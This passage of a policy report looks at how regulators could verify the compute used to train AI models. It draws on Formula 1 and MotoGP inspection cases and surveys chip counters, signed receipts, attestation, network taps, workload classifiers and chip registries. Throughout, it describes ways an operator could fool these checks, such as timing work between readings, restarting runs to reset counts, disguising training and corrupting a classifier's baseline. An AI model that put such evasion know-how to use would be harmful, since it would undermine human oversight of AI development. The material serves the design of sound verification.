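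### Formula 1's fuel-flow dispute

A sensor can also give false readings when nobody has tampered with it. Formula 1's governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), limited fuel flow to 100 kilograms per hour and checked it with a meter inside each car's fuel tank. In 2019, rival teams suspected that Ferrari's meter was giving false readings of this kind.

The meter took 2,200 readings a second, according to RaceFans, or one about every 0.45 milliseconds. Under one theory, a team could pulse the fuel so that more of it passed between readings, a technique known as aliasing. Suppose the flow rises and falls 2,200 times a second between 100 and 120 kilograms per hour. If every reading coincides with a low point, the meter will show a steady 100, but the average flow will be about 110. A technician whom RaceFans consulted estimated that this could add as much as 50 horsepower.

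#### What rivals alleged

Before the United States Grand Prix, Red Bull asked the FIA about three ways to exceed the fuel-flow limit briefly between measuring points. *How Formula 1 reacted to fuel trickery* reports that the FIA ruled all three illegal under articles 5.10.3 and 5.10.5 of the technical regulations. Red Bull had not formally accused anyone, but people in the paddock mainly suspected Ferrari, whose cars had been very fast on the straights. RaceFans reported that Ferrari's advantage appeared to shrink over the weekend of the ruling.

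Ferrari denied any wrongdoing. Its team principal, Mattia Binotto, said the team had not changed how it ran its engine since the start of the season, according to Motorsport.com's *F1 fuel legality push intensifies with extra sensor*. After the Brazilian Grand Prix, the FIA examined three fuel systems, believed to be from a Ferrari, a customer team's Ferrari-powered car and a car with another make of engine.

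#### What the FIA established

The FIA reached a settlement with Ferrari without finding that the team had broken the rules. On 28 February 2020 it announced that it had finished analysing Ferrari's engine and that the details of the settlement would stay between the two parties (FIA, 2020). They had agreed on technical commitments to improve the monitoring of all Formula 1 engines.

Formula 1's own website reported in *FIA responds to teams over Ferrari settlement objection* that the seven teams not using Ferrari engines were "surprised and shocked". The FIA (2020) responded on 5 March with a fuller statement. It said its investigation had led it to suspect that the engine did not always operate within the regulations, and that it was not fully satisfied by Ferrari's denials. But it had decided that further action might not succeed, because the matter was complex and it could not provide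 "unequivocal evidence of a breach", and it wanted to avoid a long legal dispute.

That statement refers to the engine in general and does not mention fuel flow. The link to aliasing comes from rivals' questions and press reports. Ferrari's competitors never lodged a formal protest, according to *FIA reaches settlement with Ferrari following 2019 engine investigation*.

The FIA neither cleared Ferrari nor proved anything against it, even though it had access to the car and data from its own meter. If the meter had missed any extra fuel, the FIA could not have used the meter's records to prove that the fuel was there. An AI regulator that began to doubt a counter after a training run would be in a similar position.

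#### The second meter

Several months before the settlement, the FIA had ordered a second fuel-flow meter for 2020. Beer, in *The “robust” legality crackdown in F1’s engine saga*, reports that it worked on the same principle as the first and sat in the same part of the car, but that only the FIA could see its output. The FIA could use that output to check the first meter's readings.

The new meter took its readings at random moments, so a team could not time its fuel pulses to avoid them. Its output was encrypted, so a team could not watch the reading and adjust its pulses until the reading fell. The FIA kept the meters in its own pool and allocated one to each car at the start of an event. The manufacturer, Sentronics, said the meter would make it impossible to exceed the limit, but this is a supplier's claim about its own product.

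Ordinary tamper protection would not have solved the problem. The FIA's specification for approved meters, *Technical List n°45* (2021), requires anti-tamper seals, protection against unauthorised access to the firmware, and checksums, which are short codes used to check that the firmware and calibration data are the correct versions. A meter could pass all of these checks and still give a false reading if the fuel flow rose and fell in time with its measurements.

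A compute counter could have the same flaw if it measured how busy a chip was only at fixed intervals and estimated the total from those readings. An operator could schedule the heaviest work between readings. Random intervals would make this much harder, and a counter that recorded every operation would remove the gaps.

For 2026 the FIA introduced a new meter made by the German company Allengra. Scuderia Fans, a Ferrari fan site, reports that the meter contains two measuring units that run at different and varying frequencies, and that only the FIA can read one of them. The Race's *Another F1 2026 engine loophole shut down by FIA* reports that the FIA also tightened a rule against changing the meter's temperature, but notes that this does not mean any team had planned to do so.

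Another 2026 rule shows why test conditions matter. Until 31 May, officials checked the engine's compression ratio against its limit of 16 only at ambient temperature, although engines run much hotter in a race. PlanetF1's *FIA closes compression ratio loophole with F1 2026 rule change* reports that the FIA added a further test condition from 1 June.

Formula 1 has also had trouble from relying too heavily on one instrument. At the 2024 Saudi Arabian Grand Prix, video showed Lando Norris's car moving before the start, but its transponder had not detected a jump start. Under the rules, only the transponder's reading counted, so the stewards could not penalise him. The Race's *Inside the tech system and AI policing Formula 1* reports that the FIA later added cameras and removed that restriction. A compute law could avoid this problem by applying its threshold to the computation actually performed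 and treating the chip's reading as one piece of evidence.

### The role of competitors

Several of racing's safeguards work only if a competitor uses them. The inspection of Free Devices begins with a request from a rival, and Formula 1's ruling on fuel flow began with questions from Red Bull. The Race notes that teams often raise possible loopholes with the FIA to stop others from using them. Rivals are good at this because they know how the machines work and can lose races if someone else cheats.

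Rival teams can also abuse the process. In MotoGP, stewards may reject a protest about an engine if they think it is frivolous. If an inspection finds that the engine was legal, the team that protested has to pay the other side 5,000 euros towards freight and rebuilding. Rivals have limited power even when their suspicion is justified. The seven teams, for example, could not learn the terms of Ferrari's settlement.

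Officials can handle registration, the software check, the removal of suspect tyre sensors and Formula 1's second meter without relying on rivals. In 2015, either a rival's protest or a request from the Technical Director could lead officials to compare a team's ECU with the sealed sample.

AI developers would have some of the same motives. A company that reports a large training run and accepts the legal duties that follow will not want a competitor to avoid them by under-reporting. But it would have less evidence than a racing team, which can watch a rival's speed on the same circuit. A strong new AI model might be the result of a very large training run or of better data and methods.

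Competitors could be more useful in testing the counter itself. Developers that buy the same model of chip could look for ways to fool its counter on their own machines, and competing chip designers could buy one and do the same. Both groups would need a reason to report what they found instead of exploiting it. Outsiders would have nothing to test if a company built chips only for its own data centres, unless the rules gave them something like MotoGP's seven-day inspection.

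## How a chip could count the computation in a training run

No single sensor can measure a training run's compute the way a tyre sensor measures pressure, so a regulator would have to decide what every chip should record and how to combine thousands of records into one total.

### What a chip can already measure

NVIDIA's GPUs already measure their own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these measurements: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Software can read them once a second without slowing the chip down, and a log of them also shows how long the chip was on.

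None of the nine readings is a count of operations. "GPU utilisation" is the share of time the chip was running any program, so it can be 100 per cent while most of the chip's arithmetic circuits are idle.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a chip's performance counters could supply more detailed data, including FLOP counts and patterns of memory access and of traffic between chips. But the usual tools for reading these counters are made for debugging and can be far too slow for constant use. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring system that relied on an NVIDIA profiling tool and added at least 1,200 per cent to the running time, which would stretch a two-month training run to more than two years. A permanent meter would need a way to count computation that slows training much less.

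Power is easier to measure, because a meter outside the chip can do it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests multiplying the energy a chip uses by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy. The second number is hard to determine because it depends on the type of arithmetic, the clock speed, the temperature, and how much data the chip moves to and from memory. The time of day can also matter. Meta found that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day. The same power record might fit different numbers of operations, depending on whether the chip was training a model or running a finished one.

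These measurements also don't show which training run the work belonged to. Petrie and Aarne point out that each chip in a large job, viewed alone, may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications. The operator's software, the data in the chip's memory, or the traffic between chips could identify the run. Proposals for counting compute differ mainly in which of these sources they use.

### Two ways to estimate the total

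There are two standard formulas for training compute. One starts from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula should include only the parameters used.

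The other formula starts from the hardware:

FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak computing rate that is used for useful work on the model. Chips run below their peak while they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and they do nothing useful while engineers restart a run after a fault. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the workload, and that training commonly reaches around 50 per cent.

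#### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, to compare the two formulas. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using about 30.84 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. An H100 can perform at most about 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s with the 16-bit numbers common in training.

- **From the model:** 6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP
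- **From the hardware, at full speed:** (30.84 × 10<sup>6</sup> hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s) ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Dividing the first figure by the second gives a utilisation of about 35 per cent.

A meter that recorded only chip-hours would give the larger figure, and one that counted useful operations would give the smaller. With a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Llama would be above it by the first meter and well below it by the second. At the same utilisation, the two meters would put every run that needed between about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> useful operations on opposite sides of the threshold. Llama would be above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by either meter.

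Counting the operations a chip executes could give a third figure. Developers can save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish model FLOP, which count each operation once, from hardware FLOP, which include the repeats. If Meta had repeated the whole forward pass, its chips would have executed about 8 FLOP per parameter and token instead of 6, or 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in total, to train the same model. A rule needs to specify which kind of FLOP it limits, because otherwise a developer might cross a threshold just by saving memory.

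An H100's speed also depends on the number format. Petrie and Aarne put its rate for 8-bit integers at 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, twice its 16-bit rate. Converting Meta's chip-hours at that rate would double the full-speed estimate to 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A counter should therefore keep a separate total for each format.

#### Chip-hours left over

A regulator could also compare the two estimates to look for undeclared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets others check it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. In one version, from Baker and colleagues, the verifier calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken, assuming it ran efficiently.

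If the regulator assumed 50 per cent utilisation for Llama instead of 35, that assumption alone would leave about 9.5 million chip-hours unexplained, because the declared 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would account for only about 21.3 million. At 50 per cent utilisation, the unexplained hours would be enough for another run of 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the EU threshold by itself.

Baker and colleagues recognise that honest developers could fail such a test. They suggest that the verifier estimate the utilisation achievable in practice, or even help the developer reach it. Either would narrow the gap, but a verifier who must tolerate an error of several million chip-hours can't rule out a second large run by accounting alone.

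### Counters with signed reports

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a meter that records clock cycles or another indicator of activity. The chip signs readings with a private cryptographic key. The verifier receives the matching public key before measurement starts and can use it to confirm that a reading came from that chip.

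Clock cycles measure how long a chip was active, so a cycle meter would have the same weakness as a chip-hour meter. A count of executed operations would be closer to what a compute threshold limits, although it would include repeated operations.

The verifier adds up the readings from every chip in the run, so it needs a complete list of those chips. A signed reading from one chip doesn't show how many others took part, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that without a complete list, a developer could report some chips and conceal others.

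The readings are only a few numbers per chip, so storing and sending them would take almost no memory or bandwidth. Getting the meter into enough chips would take years if it needed new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A firmware update could reach existing chips sooner, but would probably need substantial help from the chips' designers.

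As of 2026, the parts of a compute meter exist, but a complete one does not appear to. Chips have activity counters, and some can sign statements about the software they run. But the operator's own software reads the counters, as *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) points out, and that software could report invented numbers or replay old ones. The paper calls for research into tamper-resistant ways to read the counters.

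A software version is further along. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on signed records of how a model was trained. In EQTY's approach, the processors use built-in security keys to sign a record of the code and data loaded for training, and an auditor who receives the full logs can check them. The auditor could calculate the compute from those logs, but would see far more of the developer's work than a count alone reveals.

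### Receipts that follow the data

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifying the computation that produced a model by following data from chip to chip. Its design, called FlexHEG, would enclose each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a smaller "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the chip and everything outside the case, and attach a signed receipt to the results that leave.

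If chips A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result, their receipts would combine into one showing a total of X + Y + Z FLOP. A further receipt could show only that the total was below a certain limit, so the developer would not have to reveal the exact number.

Simply adding up the chips' totals would count some computation twice, because chips in a training run constantly send results back and forth. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds this total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips together performed only 3,000.

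Their solution is to keep a separate count for every chip:

1. The operator turns each chip off and on again to clear its memory.
2. The guarantee processor creates an identifier for the new session and sets its FLOP count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor puts its whole log in front of it. The log lists every chip that could have contributed to the data, with a FLOP count for each.
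4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

In the example, the returned log lists 2,000 FLOP for the first chip and 1,000 for the second. The first chip's log already contains its own 2,000, so only the second chip's 1,000 is new.

A log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically send each other. The log would add proportionally more to short messages, but they suggest that intermediate points in the network could combine the counts for groups of chips. Recording every operation in full would be much harder. They estimate that each chip might generate 10 kilobytes of description a second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte to the record every second.

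#### What the receipts would include

The count covers all the work that could have influenced a result, whether or not it did, so it may be too high. If a chip worked on an unrelated job and then joined a training run without a restart, the receipt would include the unrelated work. The count may also be too low, because it leaves out work that never leads to a message. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts to generate training text.

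Data from outside the cluster is a bigger problem. A developer could finish one run, bring the resulting model back in as "training data", and start again from zero. Petrie and Aarne offer two remedies:

- **An audit of incoming data.** The guarantee processor logs a hash, a short code calculated from the data, and an auditor later confirms where the data with that hash came from.
- **A delay.** Outside data has to wait before the cluster can use it. If each run may use at most 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the wait is three months, they calculate that reaching 10<sup>27</sup> by repeated restarts would take at least 30 months.

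Receipts could also cover cases where an honest developer trains a model in several runs. The model from a spring run would carry a signed certificate of the FLOP used to train it, and an autumn run that continued the training would start its log at that total. The regulator would not have to match two separate sets of records.

#### Cost and readiness

The guarantee processors would compute the total themselves, and the regulator would only have to check a signature. But every chip would need a second processor and a protective case that still let out the chip's heat. Petrie and Aarne don't give a price, but they suggest as a rough guide that developers would tolerate a 1 to 2 per cent increase in data-centre costs in ordinary circumstances and 5 per cent if regulation required it. They also estimate that an H100 would use about 3 per cent of its computing power if it encrypted all the traffic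 on its fast links to neighbouring chips itself.

A cheaper version would replace the network card that connects a chip to the wider cluster. Data-centre owners could fit the replacement cards to existing types of chip, but the cards would miss traffic that stays on the direct links between neighbouring chips.

The receipts were only a design when the proposal appeared in April 2025. A FlexHEG prototype existed by then, but it measured power and did not track data moving between chips. Petrie and Aarne wanted complete systems ready for large-scale use by 2027. That target looks optimistic, because a year after the proposal another group still listed on-chip monitors and tamper-proof enclosures among proposed solutions.

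### Snapshots of the model's weights

An older proposal, from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), gets the missing label from the chip's memory. It would have firmware occasionally save a copy of the model weights held there. Weights make up most of a model's parameters, and each chip usually holds only part of them. Training changes the weights step by step, so a saved copy works as a fingerprint of the run.

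The snapshot contains no operation count. The developer also has to keep a "training transcript", which includes the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would take a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the transcript that matches each snapshot. The two sides would then repeat parts of the training to check that the transcript produces weights that match the snapshot. If it does, the inspector could work out the run's total compute from the transcript, for instance with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

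This is closer than FlexHEG to MotoGP's practice of checking logs on request, because the detailed records stay with the developer until an inspector asks for them. Petrie and Aarne compare a similar scheme to the black box on an aeroplane, which investigators open only after an incident.

Shavit describes the logging on the chip as lightweight. The rest of the process is more demanding because the developer must keep large records and the inspector needs secure computers to repeat the training. Even an honest repeat may not match the original run exactly, because results can vary slightly with the hardware.

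Shavit presented the idea as a high-level design with open problems. Researchers have since tested ways of checking transcripts, but Baker and colleagues describe those experiments as limited. They also note that the strongest protection, a random order of training data fixed in advance, does not suit training in which the model generates its own data as it trains.

### Records of network traffic

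Training chips have to exchange large amounts of data, so a device that taps the network can record evidence without any change to the chips. Baker and colleagues consider taps at several levels. A tap on the links between individual chips would capture the most data, but those links carry terabytes a second and use proprietary technology. Connections between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes a second, and more open. A tap there would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds if it stored everything, so it would have to keep random samples.

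*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing the volume of data by monitoring only the boundary between a data centre and the outside world. A device would hash all the data entering and leaving and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the original data. If the verifier later questioned part of the record, the operator would have to give a secure facility data that matched the hashes. The facility would then check whether the declared work explained that data.

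The hashes could show that an operator had supplied the wrong data, but not how much computation produced it. Someone would still have to reconstruct the declared work and count its operations. A hidden training run could also take place entirely inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results of such a run from leaving unnoticed, and propose further taps inside the cluster to observe the computation more directly.

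A demonstration device is expected to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. As of April 2026, it existed only as a design. Taps within the cluster also need a reliable way to confirm from sampled traffic that the cluster ran only the program its operator declared, and nobody has found one yet.

### Telling training from other work

Even a perfect count of a chip's operations would include work other than training. Companies also use AI chips for inference (running a finished model to answer users) and for work unrelated to AI. A data centre that served a popular chatbot for a year might perform more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP without training anything.

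Training leaves physical traces. The backward pass uses more energy than the forward pass and has no counterpart in inference. The program then changes the model's weights in a step called the optimiser update. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this step stands out most clearly, because the chip is mainly moving data and draws less power.

Three experiments in 2026 tested whether such traces are enough:

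- Rahman and Tajdari collected the nine built-in readings during 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy.
- Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before.
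- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach, also on one H200. The software learned only what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm when the current departed from it. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

In the first two studies, accuracy fell when operators disguised their training, in some cases sharply.

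These are good results for single chips, but even small error rates would produce many false alarms in a data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. At that rate, a check of 10,000 chips that were all doing inference would flag about 300 of them. If Kimpson's false-alarm rate held for each of those 10,000 chips, a regulator would receive more than 1,100 alarms an hour. The regulator would need to look for patterns across many chips instead of acting on each alarm. O'Gara and colleagues suggest several signs of large-scale training, including the number of chips involved, steady operation near peak speed, and characteristic communication between them.

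Kimpson's method has the same weakness as the sealed ECUs of 2015, because later checks depend on an earlier reference that may be bad. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the software stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

Another option is to make the hardware less suitable for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry answers to users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in a big training run. A regulator could leave such groups out of the count, though better methods for training over slow connections would weaken the restriction.

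Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could move non-AI work to ordinary processors, or let the verifier classify it from the program's code and pattern of data movement. Moving the work is simpler for a regulator, but it would deprive scientists of the fastest hardware for some simulations.

#### When training includes inference

Modern training can include inference. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate many answers to a problem, and the developer then trains it on the successful ones. Generating an answer is inference and takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with about 6 for training on it.

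Suppose a model generates ten answers of equal length and trains on one. For each token of answer length, generating all ten takes 20 FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes another 6. A rule that counted only the training step would include 6 of those 26 FLOP, less than a quarter of the total. FlexHEG receipts might also omit the nine rejected answers if the chips that produced them never sent them on.

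Whether generation belongs in the total depends on the rule's purpose, so a classifier cannot settle it. If the rule is meant to estimate how capable the model has become, there is a good case for counting generation, because the model could not have learned from the successful answer without the search that found it. The regulator would then need records from the chips that generated answers as well as from those that updated the model.

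### A minimal standard report

These designs suggest what a standard report from each chip should contain. Every chip would need to use the same fields and units.

| Field | Content | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Unique identifier and model | Chip |
| Period | Start and end times, including any restarts | Chip |
| Active time | Clock cycles and seconds in use | Chip |
| Operations | Count at the start and end, separately for each number format | Chip |
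| Run | An identifier shared by every chip in the run | Operator's software, or receipts that follow the data |
| Type of work | Training, generation of training data, other inference, or non-AI work | Operator, with a classifier as a check |
| Earlier compute | FLOP already spent on the starting model and on data generated for it | Earlier reports or receipts |
| Signature | Attestation covering the other fields, which marks the operator's entries as declarations | Chip |

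The first four fields are measurements. The next three need information from outside the chip, and a simple counter is weakest there. A report should keep the two kinds visibly separate so that nobody mistakes a signed declaration for something the chip measured. Even at 500 bytes per chip, the reports for a run on 10,000 chips would total only 5 megabytes.

The developer would add one summary for the whole run, listing the chips, the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the share of operations that were repeats. Some companies keep their parameter and token counts secret, so they might prefer to show them only to an inspector.

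The regulator could then compare three figures. For a run like Llama 3.1 405B, the parameters and tokens would give 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and active time would set a ceiling of about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The operation counters should total between 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, depending on how much of the forward pass the developer repeated. A counter total of 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> would be below the ceiling but too high for those repeats to explain, so the regulator would have a specific reason to ask what else the chips had been doing.

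## What a compute report must prove to be believed

A signed compute report could have every field filled in and still mislead a regulator. It might not come from a real AI chip, or someone might have altered the chip's counter. The operator might have left some chips out, or credited some chips' work to the wrong run. MotoGP officials can deal with the first three problems fairly easily, because they keep a register of approved ECUs, can check the official software and can see every motorcycle on the grid. The fourth hardly arises, since a motorcycle can only be in one race at a time.

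### Proving that the report comes from a real chip

Attestation depends on a secret that only the chip holds. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already offer it, mainly to reassure customers who run sensitive work on rented machines. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on an H100:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to one of its GPUs.
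2. When the chip starts, permanent start-up code checks the firmware, the basic software that runs the device. The chip combines its secret with measurements of that firmware to create a second key, the attestation key. It then uses the factory key to sign a certificate for the new one.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that links the attestation key to NVIDIA's own root certificate. It uses its own trusted copy of the root, checks every signature, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
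4. The chip sends a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the firmware and driver versions.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of correct values for those versions and compares them with the report. If any value differs, the GPU is not in the expected state.

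The result shows the verifier which device it has reached and what firmware that device runs, but not how much the device has computed. A compute report would have to include the operation count in its signed contents. It should also include a fresh random number from the regulator, as Baker and colleagues recommend for signed counts, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

A regulator using this system would depend heavily on NVIDIA, which installs the keys, issues the certificates and publishes the correct values. It would have trouble checking NVIDIA's work because much of the design is secret. Gu and colleagues had to piece the design together from patents, driver code and intercepted messages, and found that NVIDIA's descriptions differ on which internal processor performs the attestation. A government that distrusted American chip companies would want more control. Baker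 and colleagues suggest that a verifier could revoke the designer's old signing keys and take over the authority to approve firmware.

Scale used to be another obstacle. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time, and in April Ansari still described the technology as unable to cover work spread over several GPUs (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that also encrypts the links between GPUs in one system. A large training run would need valid reports from thousands of chips in many such systems.

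### Showing that nobody altered the counter

Secure boot, the check in the second step above, should stop a chip from starting with unapproved firmware. The counter must also be where the operator's software cannot change it. The H100's existing performance counters do not meet that standard. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a compute meter but the weakest against a dishonest operator.

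A check at start-up also proves only that the right firmware was present at that moment. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to cover the time after that. In one, the chip would have a second counter that can only go up and advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. If an inspector found that this counter had moved, they would know the compute record was incomplete.

The operator also has physical possession of the chip. A tamper-proof device would resist any attempt to open or modify it, while a tamper-evident one would only have to show that somebody had tried. The FIA's seals on Formula 1 fuel meters are of the second kind. Ansari argues that a compute meter needs different degrees of protection against three groups:

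- **Companies avoiding costs or reporting duties** would mostly look for weaknesses in software. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot could, in principle, deal with these.
- **Well-funded groups outside government** could also attack a limited number of chips physically. Protection against them costs chip area, power and design effort.
- **States** have laboratories that can take a chip apart, but doing so for thousands of chips would be impractical. The greater danger is a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

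Ansari concludes that cheating should cost the first two groups more than complying, and that an attack by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find. This is easier to achieve than a chip nobody can break into, but it only works if somebody inspects the chips.

Existing protections justify only limited confidence. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this type. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's system is not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that confidential computing, the wider set of protections that includes this attestation, would be secure against every state.

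An update can often fix flaws in firmware, but usually not flaws in hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A racing series that found a fault in its standard control unit would have far fewer units to replace.

An intact counter would also do nothing about false information from outside the chip, which was MotoGP's problem with the inertial unit before 2019.

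### Including every chip

A regulator could receive 10,000 genuine reports with accurate counts and still not know about another 5,000 chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calls this problem completeness and distinguishes it from correctness, which is whether known chips are doing what their operator declared.

#### Registries and inspections

A chip registry would give each advanced AI chip an identifier and record its owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, according to Ansari, so registration could start at a few sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and the data centres may be hard to find.

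A registry would also help against training spread over many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that such training is less efficient and therefore needs more chips, which makes it harder to do with unregistered hardware alone. But a registry would help less as training methods get better at combining different types of chip, because older, unregistered chips would become more useful.

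The United States does not yet have the records for a full registry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that export records show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many it has now. Only certain approved foreign data centres must keep inventories and report on them twice a year.

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the records. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but intrusive and expensive, and inspectors can be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged conspiracy to smuggle chips to China, in part by deceiving inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the people showing them round and test whether the equipment works. A signed response from the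 chip would be better evidence than a serial number on a label, so attestation could make these visits more reliable.

A regulator could make two cheaper checks between visits. It could ask an owner at short notice to return a randomly chosen chip, which would be difficult if the owner no longer had it. It could also measure how quickly a chip answers a message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres from the server. This would help show that a registered chip had stayed in the right country, but would not find an unregistered one.

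Finding undeclared computing requires other evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes supply-chain records and satellite images, which can show the distinctive buildings and cooling equipment of large data centres. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* proposes accounting for the electricity on a country's grid. That could limit how much undeclared computing is possible, but it leaves out data centres with their own power supply.

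#### What the unexplained hours could hide

Compute accounting addresses another gap, undeclared work on chips the regulator already knows about. The chip-hours the regulator cannot match to verified work set an upper limit on the size of any hidden run on those chips.

Consider a data centre with 20,000 H100s over 90 days. It has 43.2 million chip-hours. If the regulator can show that 95 per cent of them went on other work, 2.16 million are left. At the H100's peak 16-bit rate of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, the largest possible hidden run is:

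(2.16 × 10<sup>6</sup> hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s) ≈ 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The regulator could therefore rule out a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP without knowing what happened in those hours. At a more realistic 50 per cent utilisation, a hidden run could have used only 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the regulator had explained only 90 per cent of the hours, the limit at full speed would be 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the regulator could not rule out a run above the EU threshold.

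The necessary share rises with the size of the data centre, because a fixed threshold becomes a smaller part of its total capacity:

| H100s | Chip-hours in 90 days | Share to explain for a 10<sup>25</sup> limit | Share to explain for a 10<sup>26</sup> limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10.8 million | 74% | None: the data centre is too small |
| 20,000 | 43.2 million | 93.5% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 216 million | 98.7% | 87% |

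These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic at full speed. At the H100's doubled 8-bit rate, the regulator could leave only half as many hours unexplained.

Small gaps can also add up across reporting periods and data centres. Four consecutive 90-day periods with the same 5 per cent gap would leave room for about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

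The method is much less precise when the regulator has to estimate how long the declared work should have taken. In the Llama 3.1 example, such an estimate left millions of chip-hours unexplained.

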